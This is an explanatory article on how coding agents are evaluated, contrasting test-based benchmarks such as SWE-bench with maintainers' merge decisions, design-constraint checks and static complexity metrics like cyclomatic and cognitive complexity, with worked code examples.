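# Complexity and technical debt in AI-written code: judging coding agents beyond passing tests

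## Coding agents, test-based benchmarks and maintainability

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code repository, edits files in it and runs commands to complete a programming task. Researchers and companies mostly rank coding agents by the share of tasks on which their code passes a set of tests. A good score is evidence that the code works, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard the code will be to correct or extend. This matters because people keep changing useful code for as long as they use it.

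Software teams have long had tools meant to estimate, from the source code alone, how hard code will be to maintain. Some compute a complexity score, such as cognitive complexity, which rises as the flow of a function becomes harder to follow. Others estimate technical debt, the future cost of having chosen a quicker or poorer solution now. Researchers have begun to apply both kinds of score to agent-written code. How useful these scores are depends on what the tests miss, so this section discusses the tests first.

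### From issue to patch

An agent's task usually starts from an issue, a written bug report or feature request. The issue belongs to a repository, which contains a software project's files and the history of their changes. Repositories can be very large, so the agent must first find the few relevant lines. It searches for names mentioned in the issue, opens the likely files and traces function calls. Then it edits the code, runs it, reads the error messages and edits again. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as locating code, modifying files and validating the changes by running them. The result is a patch, a set of edits to the repository. A pull request is a patch submitted for review and merging.

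Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from past examples of this process. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that developers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without the developers' fix, and kept only the cases in which the fix made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the agent receives the issue and the repository as it stood just before the fix, and has to write its own patch. On average, the repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests, and the developers' fix touches about 33 lines.

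OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for fairness, and for a while this subset was the standard benchmark. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it, partly because leading models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training, as its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, list newer benchmarks in the same format, including SWE-bench Pro, which draws on professional codebases, and FeatBench, which asks for new features.

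### One task, part by part

The SWE-bench dataset names each task after its project and pull request, so the task django__django-11451 refers to pull request 11451 of Django, a Python framework for building websites.

The issue text comes first. Augustin, in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported that one of Django's login functions did pointless work. The function takes a username and a password, looks the user up in the database and checks the password. A website can offer several ways to log in, however, and Django may call this function for a visitor who is using a different one and has supplied neither a username nor a password. In that case the function still searched the database for a user with no username, which no user can lack, and could go on to run the password hasher, a computation that is slow on purpose. Augustin noticed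 the stray query while writing tests for another login method. He also proposed the remedy:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The starting code is the repository just before anyone acted on this report. The reference patch, also called the gold patch, is the developers' own change. Here it is exactly the two lines above, placed before the database lookup, so an agent that reads the ticket carefully already has the answer, though this is not true of every task. The dataset keeps reference patches in a separate field, with a note to anyone attempting the task: "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem".

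The agent never sees the tests, which come in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the starting code and pass once the reference patch is applied. Django's test file, available in a later version as Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, contains a fail-to-pass test that tries to log in with no credentials, then with only a username, then with only a password. Each attempt must make no database queries and never run the hasher.

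Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch, and they check that an agent's patch hasn't broken existing behaviour. One in the same file requires the hasher to run exactly once whether or not the username exists. Otherwise Django could respond faster for unknown usernames, and an outsider could time the responses to work out which accounts are real. An agent that tried to fix the issue by deleting the hasher call for unknown users would fail this test.

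To grade a task, the benchmark software applies the agent's patch and the developers' test changes to the starting code and runs both groups of tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a failure to submit any valid patch all count as the same failure. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that an agent resolves, so resolving 300 of 500 tasks gives a rate of 60%. Because the text of the patch isn't graded, a two-line patch and a 200-line patch score the same if they pass the same tests.

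### Two patches that pass the same tests

A toy version of the Django task makes the consequences easier to follow. Suppose a small project has one helper function that checks a login:

```python
def find_user(username, password):
    user = load_user(username)       # one database query
    if user is None:
        hash_password(password)      # hides that the user is unknown
        return None
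    if verify(user, password):
        return user
    return None
```

Two other functions call this helper. One serves the website's login page, and the other serves the API, through which other programs log in. The reported issue is that API requests without a password still cause a database query. The hidden fail-to-pass test sends such a request to the API and counts the queries. The pass-to-pass tests check that ordinary users can still log in by either route.

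One agent adds a short branch to the existing helper:

```diff
 def find_user(username, password):
+    if username is None or password is None:
+        return None
     user = load_user(username)
```

Another agent leaves the helper alone, copies it under a new name, edits the copy and points the API at it:

```diff
+def find_user_api(username, password):
+    if username is None or password is None:
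+        return None
+    user = load_user(username)
+    if user is None:
+        hash_password(password)
+        return None
+    if verify(user, password):
+        return user
+    return None

 def api_login(request):
-    return find_user(request.username, request.password)
+    return find_user_api(request.username, request.password)
```

We can call these the branch patch and the copy patch. Both pass every test, so both resolve the task and get the same benchmark score. But with the copy patch, unlike the branch patch, the website's login page still makes the useless query when a visitor leaves the password out. No test covers that case, because the issue mentioned only the API.

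The larger difference shows up later, if the project changes how it verifies passwords. A developer would need to edit only one function after the branch patch, but two after the copy patch, and would have to know that both exist. Missing one would leave the API and the website with different password rules.

### What maintainability means

The usual definition of maintainability comes from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that sorts software quality into nine characteristics. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the 2023 edition unchanged as *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). Under this definition, software is maintainable if it can be "modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". Modifications include corrections, improvements and adaptation to new requirements or a new environment.

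The standard divides maintainability into five parts:

- Modularity is the capability to keep a change in one component from affecting the others.
- Reusability is the capability to serve in more than one system, or as material for building something else.
- Analysability concerns how well maintainers can judge the effect of a planned change, trace the cause of a failure or find the parts that need editing.
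- Modifiability is the capability to undergo change without picking up defects or losing quality.
- Testability is the capability to support objective, feasible tests of whether the software meets a requirement.

The copy patch does badly on most of these. It hurts analysability because a developer tracing a login fault may find one function and miss the other. It hurts modifiability because a correct edit to one function can leave the project inconsistent. Thorough testing now takes two sets of tests, and a developer adding a third way to log in has to choose between two similar-looking helpers.

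The copy patch, however, is more modular, because a later change to the API's login rules cannot affect the website. If the team expects the two routes to follow different rules soon, copying the helper is defensible, and some experienced developers would do it. The branch patch is better only if the two routes continue to need the same check. That seems more likely for a login check, but nothing in the code guarantees it.

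Maintainability is easy to confuse with functional correctness and performance. Functional correctness means that the code does what the task asks. Benchmarks judge it by tests, and the two patches tie on those tests. Performance concerns the time and resources the code uses, and the standard lists it separately, as performance efficiency. The original Django issue was a complaint about performance. The old code gave the right answer, but only after a wasted query and sometimes a wasted hash. The Django test counts queries, so a patch that passes it has met a performance requirement. In principle, tests can check any quality that shows up when the code runs. Maintainability is harder to test because it shows up when someone next changes the code, which has not happened yet.

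Readability, meaning how easily a person can follow a given piece of code, is closer to maintainability but still differs from it. The standard has no separate entry for readability; the nearest is analysability. Each of the two functions that the copy patch leaves behind is as readable as the function that the branch patch leaves behind. The copy patch is still harder to maintain, because there are two functions and neither contains any sign that the other exists.

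A note in the standard lets maintainability be interpreted either as an inherent capability of the product or as the quality that maintainers experience when they do the work. Under the first interpretation, it makes sense to examine the code itself. Under the second, it makes sense to give someone a downstream task, a later change that must build on the earlier patch, and see how the work goes. The phrase "intended maintainers" allows for that someone to be another agent, as may now be the case, and code that slows a person down doesn't necessarily slow an agent down as much.

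### What a tool can learn from source text

Static analysis means measuring or checking source code without running it. In the standard's vocabulary, it gives a "white box" view of software, while tests of the running system give a "black box" view. The term usually refers to automatic tools, though a person reading code with a checklist is also doing static analysis.

Such a tool typically begins by parsing the code, or working out its grammatical structure. For example, it identifies which functions a file contains, and that one of them contains an `if` statement, which in turn contains a `return`. From this structure alone, the tool can count lines, functions and branches, measure how deeply conditions are nested, list which functions call which others, and flag unused variables. It can also find two stretches of code that match apart from a few names. Many tools report such duplication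 as a code smell, a pattern that suggests poor design even though the code may work.

A tool that never runs the code does not observe how long a query takes or which values users send. It also has no independent description of what the code is for, so it cannot distinguish a deliberate difference between two functions from an oversight. The current code does not show how often developers have had to return to a function, although the repository's history does.

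How the two login patches compare depends on what a tool counts. The branch patch adds 2 lines and the copy patch adds 11. A duplicate detector would flag only the copy patch, if its threshold is low enough to catch such a short function. A tool that scores each function separately for branching would give the same score to the function the branch patch edits and the function the copy patch adds, because they are identical except for the name. If the tool then averages over the versions of the helper, the copy patch rates as simpler, because it leaves one function with two `if` statements and one with three, an average of 2.5, while the branch patch leaves a single function with three. If the tool adds the scores instead, the copy patch rates as more complex, with five against three.

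The tests and tools miss some of what matters. The tests do not cover whether the website's login page should have received the same fix. A duplicate detector can at most point to two similar functions, one of which lacks a check, and leave a person to decide whether the gap is intentional. Neither the tests nor the detector can show whether anybody will ever edit the login code again. If nobody does, the duplicate will do almost no harm.

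In Django itself, the answer to that last question turned out to be yes. A later ticket, *Centralize mitigations against timing attacks targeting user enumeration*, concerns the same protection that the toy helper imitates, the extra hashing that hides whether a username exists. In it, a contributor proposed moving this logic into two shared helper functions and rewriting three existing functions around them. This proposal came years after the two-line fix, and it was needed because similar logic existed in several places.

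The standard treats static measures as a way to predict, early in development, how the finished system will behave. Predicting maintenance for the two login patches would also require guessing which changes the project will need next, because the source code doesn't contain that information.

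## Is passing the tests enough?

The branch patch and the copy patch tie on the tests and differ in upkeep. The general argument behind that example is short:

1. A test suite checks only a sample of a program's behaviour.
2. After a project merges code, people or agents come back to read and change it.
3. The same change costs more in some code than in other code that behaves identically.
4. So two patches that pass the same tests can differ in value.

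Passing the tests may not be enough for two reasons. First, tests only sample behaviour, so one of two passing patches may contain a bug that no test reaches, though more tests can catch it. Second, even if the tests were complete and both patches were certain to behave identically, one could still make the next change harder, and no number of extra tests on today's behaviour would show it. Most of the evidence doesn't separate the two problems.

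### Objections to the premises

Few people dispute that tests only sample a program's behaviour. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies of how researchers judge machine-written patches, starts from this premise. The natural objection is that the problem lies in weak tests, and that stronger tests would fix it.

Stronger tests can catch wrong patches that the existing tests miss. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified by covering code that the existing tests did not reach, and by generating plausible but wrong patches to find out what the tests let through. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place. However, Wu and colleagues point out that an added test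 can also reject a valid patch, for instance because it expects an error message or an interface that only the reference patch has. The 19.78% figure is therefore an estimate, and may be too high.

People write plenty of code that nobody touches again, such as one-off analysis scripts and prototypes, so we can't assume that someone will come back to the code. The extra work to expect from a patch is the chance of a later change multiplied by the extra time that change would take. If there is a one in ten chance that anybody edits the login code again, and the duplicate function would take that person an extra half hour, the expected extra work from the copy patch is three minutes, which is too little to worry much about.

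In the projects used for coding benchmarks, merged code is likely to need changing later. Every SWE-bench task exists because a developer had to change code that the project had already merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of being fixed later were 1.62 times those of human pull requests from the same repositories.

An example makes it easier to see how code that behaves the same can differ in the cost of changing it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, who work for a company that sells a coding agent, describe a task from a C++ project. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and then use it wherever the code prints a warning. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer, meaning a person with the authority to accept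 changes to the project, wanted the whole message to go through the new function:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Today the output is the same. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the first line of each such message will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen.

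Perhaps this matters less if agents do the later maintenance. They already do a lot of it. Barnett found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to merged agent pull requests came from the same agent. In an August 2025 study, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggested that AI systems might need tidy code less than people do, since they have better short-term memory, type faster and cost less. METR thought this somewhat unlikely, because documentation and code quality seem useful to anyone as a project grows. The argument that agents need tidy code less looks strong for matters such as formatting but weaker for the logging example, where an agent that changes `LOG_WARNING()` still has to check every place that prints a warning. The check takes an agent less effort than a person, but it still takes some, and the agent may not know that it needs to make it. Researchers have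 begun to give agents follow-up tasks to test whether badly structured code really hinders them less.

A bolder objection is that nobody will need to maintain code at all, because an agent can throw the old version away and write a new one. This works when something other than the code records what the code must do. A complete set of tests would be enough, but real tests cover only some of a program's behaviour, and users come to depend on behaviour that no test checks. If the toy login project had no test for the extra password hashing that hides unknown usernames, an agent rewriting the login function from its tests would have no reason to include the hashing. The agent could read the old code first, but then the clarity of that code matters again. The ability to rewrite code easily therefore weakens the case for maintainable code most in small programs with thorough tests, whereas benchmarks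 mostly draw on large, old projects.

Even if all the premises are true, it follows only that two passing patches *can* differ. If the differences are usually tiny, or if the agents that pass more tests also write better code, ranking agents by resolve rate does little harm.

### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

METR published the most direct evidence on this question in March 2026. It asked four active maintainers to review agents' patches as they would review real pull requests. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. These three projects are among the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified and supplied 95 of its 500 tasks. The patches came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from OpenAI's GPT-5.

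The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests, according to METR's counts for each model. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. Those 31 patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those tasks. METR therefore assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests.

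METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The usual automatic checks would not run on such old versions of the projects, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favours the agents.

Two careful maintainers can disagree about the same patch. To measure this noise, METR mixed in 47 reference patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that rate as the ceiling and divided every merge rate by it, so a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. The maintainers rated the reference patches as about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, which suggests that many of their rejections were over final details.

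After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with about 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

The adjustment is sensible but rests on only 47 patches, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars don't include. If the true figure were 55%, the gap would shrink to roughly 16 points but not disappear. A more serious worry is that developers had already been able to revise the reference patches in response to comments, and a maintainer might even have recognised one.

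METR stresses that each agent submitted one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comment, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request until the maintainer is satisfied. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and it expects that better prompting would remove many of the faults. This caveat limits any comparison with human developers. It does less to defend the test scores as a measure of quality, because the maintainers reviewed the same first attempts that were tested.

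The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. A patch could fail on core functionality, meaning that it did not properly fix the issue. It could break other code. Or it could fail on code quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. METR put a few refusals in a residual category. The mix changed from model to model:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | What METR reports about the maintainers' reviews |
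|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | The starting point for the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more patches accepted, but also more passing patches with core functionality faults |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Little change in acceptance; many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models |
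| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly an improvement in code quality |

Ranking models by tests can hide differences between them. The last three models had 60, 61 and 63 patches that passed the tests, but the maintainers' decisions showed clearer differences. METR also estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, each model can complete half the time. The estimate for GPT-5 fell from 39 minutes based on tests to 2 based on maintainers' decisions, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 50 to 8. METR calls these estimates unstable, but instability alone is unlikely to explain such large drops. It is much less certain that the gap is growing over time. Merge rates rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is no longer statistically significant when METR counts only the models that led the field at their release.

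A maintainer's decision may not be the right yardstick either. A maintainer who rejects a patch on quality grounds is predicting that it will cause trouble, and nobody in METR's study tested that prediction by changing the code later. Maintainers can also be wrong to accept a patch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes that were meant to make programs faster, and 9 of the 30 merged ones brought no significant gain or made matters worse. Maintainers may also be prejudiced against AI-written code. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that their reasons for flagging or closing low-quality AI pull requests ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me". METR hid the authorship of its patches but concedes that style may have given some of them away.

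METR's August 2025 study was a smaller attempt at the same comparison, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. About 38% of the attempts passed the human developers' tests, give or take 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was mergeable as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had faults in documentation, three in formatting or typing, and two had other quality problems. One had an error in core functionality that the developers' tests missed.

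METR roughly estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work took on average. The estimate is based on only four patches, and the people who made it had not written the original code, so the study is more useful as a list of what goes wrong than as a measurement. Most of the faults were small, and an instruction such as "add the documentation" might have prevented several of them.

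### Agents and a project's design decisions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, asked a narrower question, whether agents follow the design decisions that a project's developers have already made, which they call design constraints. A constraint might cover which errors a function should catch, or which existing helper new code should reuse. Developers seldom record these constraints in one place, and the constraints tend to come up in code review, when one developer objects to another's patch.

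SWE-Shield is a benchmark of 495 tasks from six projects, with 1,787 constraints attached to them. Language models extracted the constraints from past review discussions and matched them to the tasks, and people then checked the matches. Three language models judge whether a patch satisfies each constraint, violates it or falls outside its scope, and the majority decides. Two experienced developers checked a sample of the verdicts and agreed with 80.8% of them.

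The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in several agent programs. On SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agents passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time, but they satisfied every applicable constraint on only 33% to 43% of the tasks. They violated at least one constraint on 36% to 43%. On the rest, no constraint applied to the agent's patch, so those patches should not be counted as bad.

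Whether a patch passed the tests had almost no association with whether it respected the constraints. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), was at most 0.12 for every agent. Errors by the judges would make a real association look weaker, but if the judges are wrong about a fifth of the time, a measured 0.12 corresponds to a true value of roughly 0.2, which is still weak. A better reason for caution is that some of the developers' own patches also broke constraints. A violation is evidence against a patch, but projects evidently merge some patches that have one.

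The researchers also partly tested METR's caveat about feedback by giving each agent the constraints for its task and asking it to revise its patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.15% to 30.80%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 39.92% to 35.27%. Every model except GPT-5 then passed slightly fewer tests than before. The guidance helped less than one might have hoped, but a real reviewer would point to the offending line, which is easier to act on than a general rule.

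### Failures that better tests would catch

Some of what researchers call design failures are failures of behaviour. Yu and colleagues open with a Django issue about duplicate query results. Developers merged a fix that called `distinct()`, which removes duplicates, and it passed every test. They later reverted it because it did not work properly on PostgreSQL databases, and the issue stayed open for nearly ten years. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro wrote the same fix and passed the SWE-bench tests, but a test that ran the code on PostgreSQL would have exposed the fault.

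The same goes for another of their examples, a Django function that locks a file. The constraint is that the function should catch only `BlockingIOError`, the error Python raises when the lock isn't available immediately. The agent's patch caught `OSError`, a much wider family of operating-system errors, so it could hide a real fault. A test could trigger one of those other errors and check that the function lets it through.

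A third example from SWE-Shield shows a different kind of problem. The project already had code for computing minimum and maximum values, and the constraint was to reuse it. Even when given this constraint, the agent sometimes wrote its own version of the same logic. If the two versions give the same results, no test of behaviour can tell them apart. The two-stream warnings and the copied login helper are problems of the same kind. Someone would notice them when changing the code later, or when reading it and considering what a later change would involve.

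METR's categories divide in roughly the same way. Better tests could in principle catch faults in core functionality and damage to other code, but not most code quality faults. The SWE-ABS result comes from the same benchmark, so it allows a crude estimate of how much of METR's gap better tests could close. If stronger tests would reject one in five passing patches, and maintainers would refuse about half, better tests would catch less than half of the patches that maintainers refuse. The agents and the samples of tasks differ, so little more than the direction of this estimate is reliable.

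The line between the two kinds of failure also moves as benchmark designers invent new checks. Lu and colleagues run an agent's own tests on the old code and require them to fail, since a test that passes before the fix is weak evidence that the fix works. They limit which files a patch may touch and how much it may grow. For readability and design, they still have a language model compare the patch with criteria that a maintainer wrote. Such judgements take a lot of work to set up and are open to dispute, whereas static analysis gives the same answer every time with almost no effort, which explains its appeal.

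### Results on current models

The newest model in METR's merge study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and the models Yu and colleagues tested are about as old. The closest results for current models come from benchmarks that include maintainers' standards in their grading. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses tasks and criteria from open-source maintainers, who mark some criteria as blockers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch in the previous edition scores zero if it fails any blocker, and the published score averages five attempts at each task.

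Claude Opus 5.5 leads FrontierCode 2.0 with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, Grok 4.7 with 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon with 26.3%. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports higher scores on 100 tasks written by practising engineers. Like FrontierCode 2.0, it uses blockers to represent what a maintainer would refuse to merge, but patches can earn partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%.

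These scores are far from perfect, but they aren't a good measure of maintainability, because Pigott chose tasks that current models find difficult and most of the criteria can be checked by running code. Cognition, which has a commercial interest in showing that coding agents still have room to improve, also counts many faults of behaviour as blockers. One of its examples is a patch that fixes a bug in one place but leaves the same bug in a parallel piece of code, as the copy patch did on the website's login page. A hidden test could catch that kind of fault. Neither benchmark's headline scores show how many patches worked correctly and fell short only on quality, so they don't show whether METR's "roughly half" still holds for current models.

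## How cyclomatic and cognitive complexity are counted, and what they track

The two complexity scores that static-analysis tools report most often are cyclomatic complexity, from 1976, and cognitive complexity, which the software company SonarSource introduced in 2017 to improve on it. Anyone can calculate either score by hand, but it is harder to establish whether people find higher-scoring code more difficult to understand. Experiments suggest that they do, with heavy qualifications.

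### Counting paths

In the 1970s, some programming teams limited the length of programs, for instance to 50 lines, to keep them manageable. McCabe objected in *A Complexity Measure* (1976) that length is a poor guide to how manageable a program is. A 50-line program made of 25 consecutive `if` statements can have 2^25, or about 33.5 million, routes through it, and testers would probably try only a small share of them.

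A program with a loop can have infinitely many routes, so McCabe counted only independent paths, a minimal set from which one can build all the others by adding and subtracting. In a graph of the function, each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. With *e* edges and *n* nodes, a single function has *e* − *n* + 2 independent paths, which is its cyclomatic complexity.

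Here is a function that adds up the prices of all orders that customers have paid for and the shop has shipped:

```python
def revenue(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if order.paid:
            if order.shipped:
                total += order.price
    return total
```

Its graph has six nodes: the opening line, the loop's test for another order, the two `if` tests, the addition and the `return`. Eight edges connect them, so the score is 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. Nobody has to draw the graph, because McCabe showed that the score always equals the number of decisions plus one. This function has three decisions, one for the loop and one for each `if`.

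McCabe counted `if a and b` as two conditions because it does the same job as one `if` inside another. For a `switch` statement, which picks one of several cases by comparing a value against a list, he counted one less than the number of cases. A function that uses a `switch` to turn ten error codes into ten messages, with a default message for anything else, has eleven cases and therefore ten conditions, which gives it a score of 11.

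That is one more than the limit of 10 that McCabe set for his own projects, yet almost anybody could read the function at a glance. The score is high because cyclomatic complexity counts paths, and each case is a separate path. This makes sense for testing, since each message needs its own test. McCabe called the limit "reasonable, but not magical" and allowed large case statements to exceed it.

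McCabe had limited evidence that cyclomatic complexity tracks reliability. A project team gave him 24 Fortran subroutines from a graphics system, some with scores as high as 64, and ranking them by complexity closely matched the team's own ranking by reliability. The team had picked those subroutines because they were troublesome, so there was no ordinary code to compare them with.

Modern tools also differ in what they count. According to MathWorks' *Cyclomatic Complexity* page, its tool does not count "and" and "or" as decisions. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) adds a point for each `assert`, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Cyclomatic scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if their tools follow the same rules.

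### Counting interruptions

In *Cognitive Complexity*, the SonarSource white paper that defines the newer score, Campbell (2021) accepts cyclomatic complexity as a guide to how many tests a function needs, but objects that functions with equal scores can differ greatly in how hard they are to read. She also points out that every function starts at 1, so a class of 30 one-line functions scores 30, the same as a small class with tangled logic can.

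Cognitive complexity starts at zero. It rises whenever something breaks the reader's progress from top to bottom, and rises faster when the break sits inside another one:

| What the code contains | Points |
|---|---|
| `if`, a loop, `switch`, `catch` or a one-line conditional expression | 1, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it |
| `else if` or `else` | 1, however deep it sits |
| An unbroken run of the same logical operator, such as `a and b and c` | 1 for the whole run |
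| A jump to a label, or out of several loops at once | 1 |
| Recursion, where functions call themselves or each other in a circle | 1 for each function in the circle |
| The function itself, `try`, `finally`, an early `return`, a plain `break` or `continue` | 0 |
| A function defined inside another function | 0, but the code inside it usually counts as one level deeper |

Campbell adds no nesting penalty for an `else` because the reader has already made the mental effort at the `if`. She adds nothing to the score for an early `return` because it often makes code clearer. She also makes a few exceptions for particular languages, such as one for Python's decorators, which routinely wrap one function in another.

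Cognitive complexity adds one point for a whole `switch`, including all its cases, so the error-code function scores 1, compared with 11 on the cyclomatic count. Nesting can raise the cognitive score above the cyclomatic one. Five `if` statements in a row have a cognitive score of 5, while five nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Cyclomatic complexity is 6 in both arrangements. The cognitive score for *d* nested `if` statements is *d*(*d* + 1)/2.

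Campbell says she chose programmers' intuitions over a mathematical model, and she did not derive these weights from experiments. The rule that a third level of nesting adds exactly three points is therefore an informed opinion, which may be a good one but needs testing with people who read code.

Studies often report the two scores alongside two simpler measures. Logical lines of code is the number of lines that are neither blank nor comments. Halstead volume is the number of operators and operands in the code, counting repeats, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. The statement `total = total + price` has five operators and operands, four of them distinct, so its volume is 5 × log₂ 4 = 10.

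### One function written four ways

A developer who wants a lower cognitive score for `revenue` has several options. The original scores 6, with 1 for the loop, 2 for the outer `if` and 3 for the inner one. One common rewrite uses guard clauses, which deal with the unwanted cases first and skip them:

```python
def revenue(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if not order.paid:
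            continue
        if not order.shipped:
            continue
        total += order.price
    return total
```

Both `if` statements now sit one level deep, so the score is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Joining the two conditions removes one of them:

```python
def revenue(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if order.paid and order.shipped:
            total += order.price
    return total
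```

This version scores 4, with 1 for the loop, 2 for the `if` and 1 for the `and`. Or the developer can leave the logic alone and move it to a helper function:

```python
def revenue(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        total += revenue_from(order)
    return total

def revenue_from(order):
    if order.paid:
        if order.shipped:
            return order.price
    return 0
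```

The main function scores 1 and the helper scores 3, because its outer `if` no longer sits inside a loop.

| Version | Cognitive complexity | Cyclomatic complexity | Logical lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Guard clauses | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Joined conditions | 4 | 4, or 3 if the tool ignores "and" | 6 |
| Helper function | 4 (1 + 3) | 5 (2 + 3) | 10 |

All four versions do the same thing. The joined version is probably the easiest to read because one line states the whole rule. The helper version is the longest, and a reader has to look in two places unless the name `revenue_from` is enough, in which case its main function is the simplest of the four. People could reasonably prefer either version. The two tie for the lowest cognitive score, but the helper version has the worst cyclomatic score.

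The version that is easiest to read may not be the easiest to change. If the shop wants to log every unpaid order, the version with guard clauses needs one extra line above the first `continue`. In the joined version, the developer first has to separate the two conditions.

Lower scores deserve some suspicion when they come from moving code into helpers. *McCabe's cyclomatic complexity and accounting fraud* (Shape of Code, 2018) describes splitting four `if`/`else` choices out of a main function into four small functions. The main function's cyclomatic score drops to 1 and each new function scores 2, but the program still has exactly as many possible routes through it. The per-function score leaves out the complexity that has moved into the relationship between the functions.

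A user made a similar complaint about cognitive complexity in the SonarSource forum thread Sonar Community's *S3776*. His C# function for removing control characters from text scored 19. Moving parts of it into small inner functions lowered the score to 17. When he moved those functions outside, the main function's score fell to 5 by his count, or 6 by Campbell's rules, even though the code kept the same shape. SonarSource's staff agreed that the tool should score inner functions separately. With that change, both rewrites would have low scores, so comparisons of codebases should check whether a lower score reflects simpler logic or just shorter functions.

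### What happens when people read the code

SonarSource's early evidence for cognitive complexity was that developers acted on its warnings. In 22 open-source projects, Campbell found an acceptance rate of 77%, judged by whether teams fixed the code that the tool had flagged. This is weak support, because people also fix code to make a warning go away.

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) carried out the first independent test of the metric in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*. They searched for published experiments that had measured how well people understood code they read. Of 56 relevant papers, ten had usable data, covering 427 snippets and about 24,000 individual evaluations. None of the original experimenters had been studying cognitive complexity. Muñoz Barón and colleagues scored every snippet for cognitive complexity and averaged the readers' results for each one.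 They then calculated the correlation between the two within each experiment and combined the correlations.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. If the score tracks how hard code is to understand, it should correlate positively with reading time and negatively with both the number of correct answers and ratings for ease of understanding. In the brain-scan experiment, harder code should lower a signal that the experimenters used to gauge concentration, so that correlation should also be negative.

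| Measure of understanding | Experiments | Snippets | Combined correlation | Range across results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Readers' ratings | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Brain scan | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
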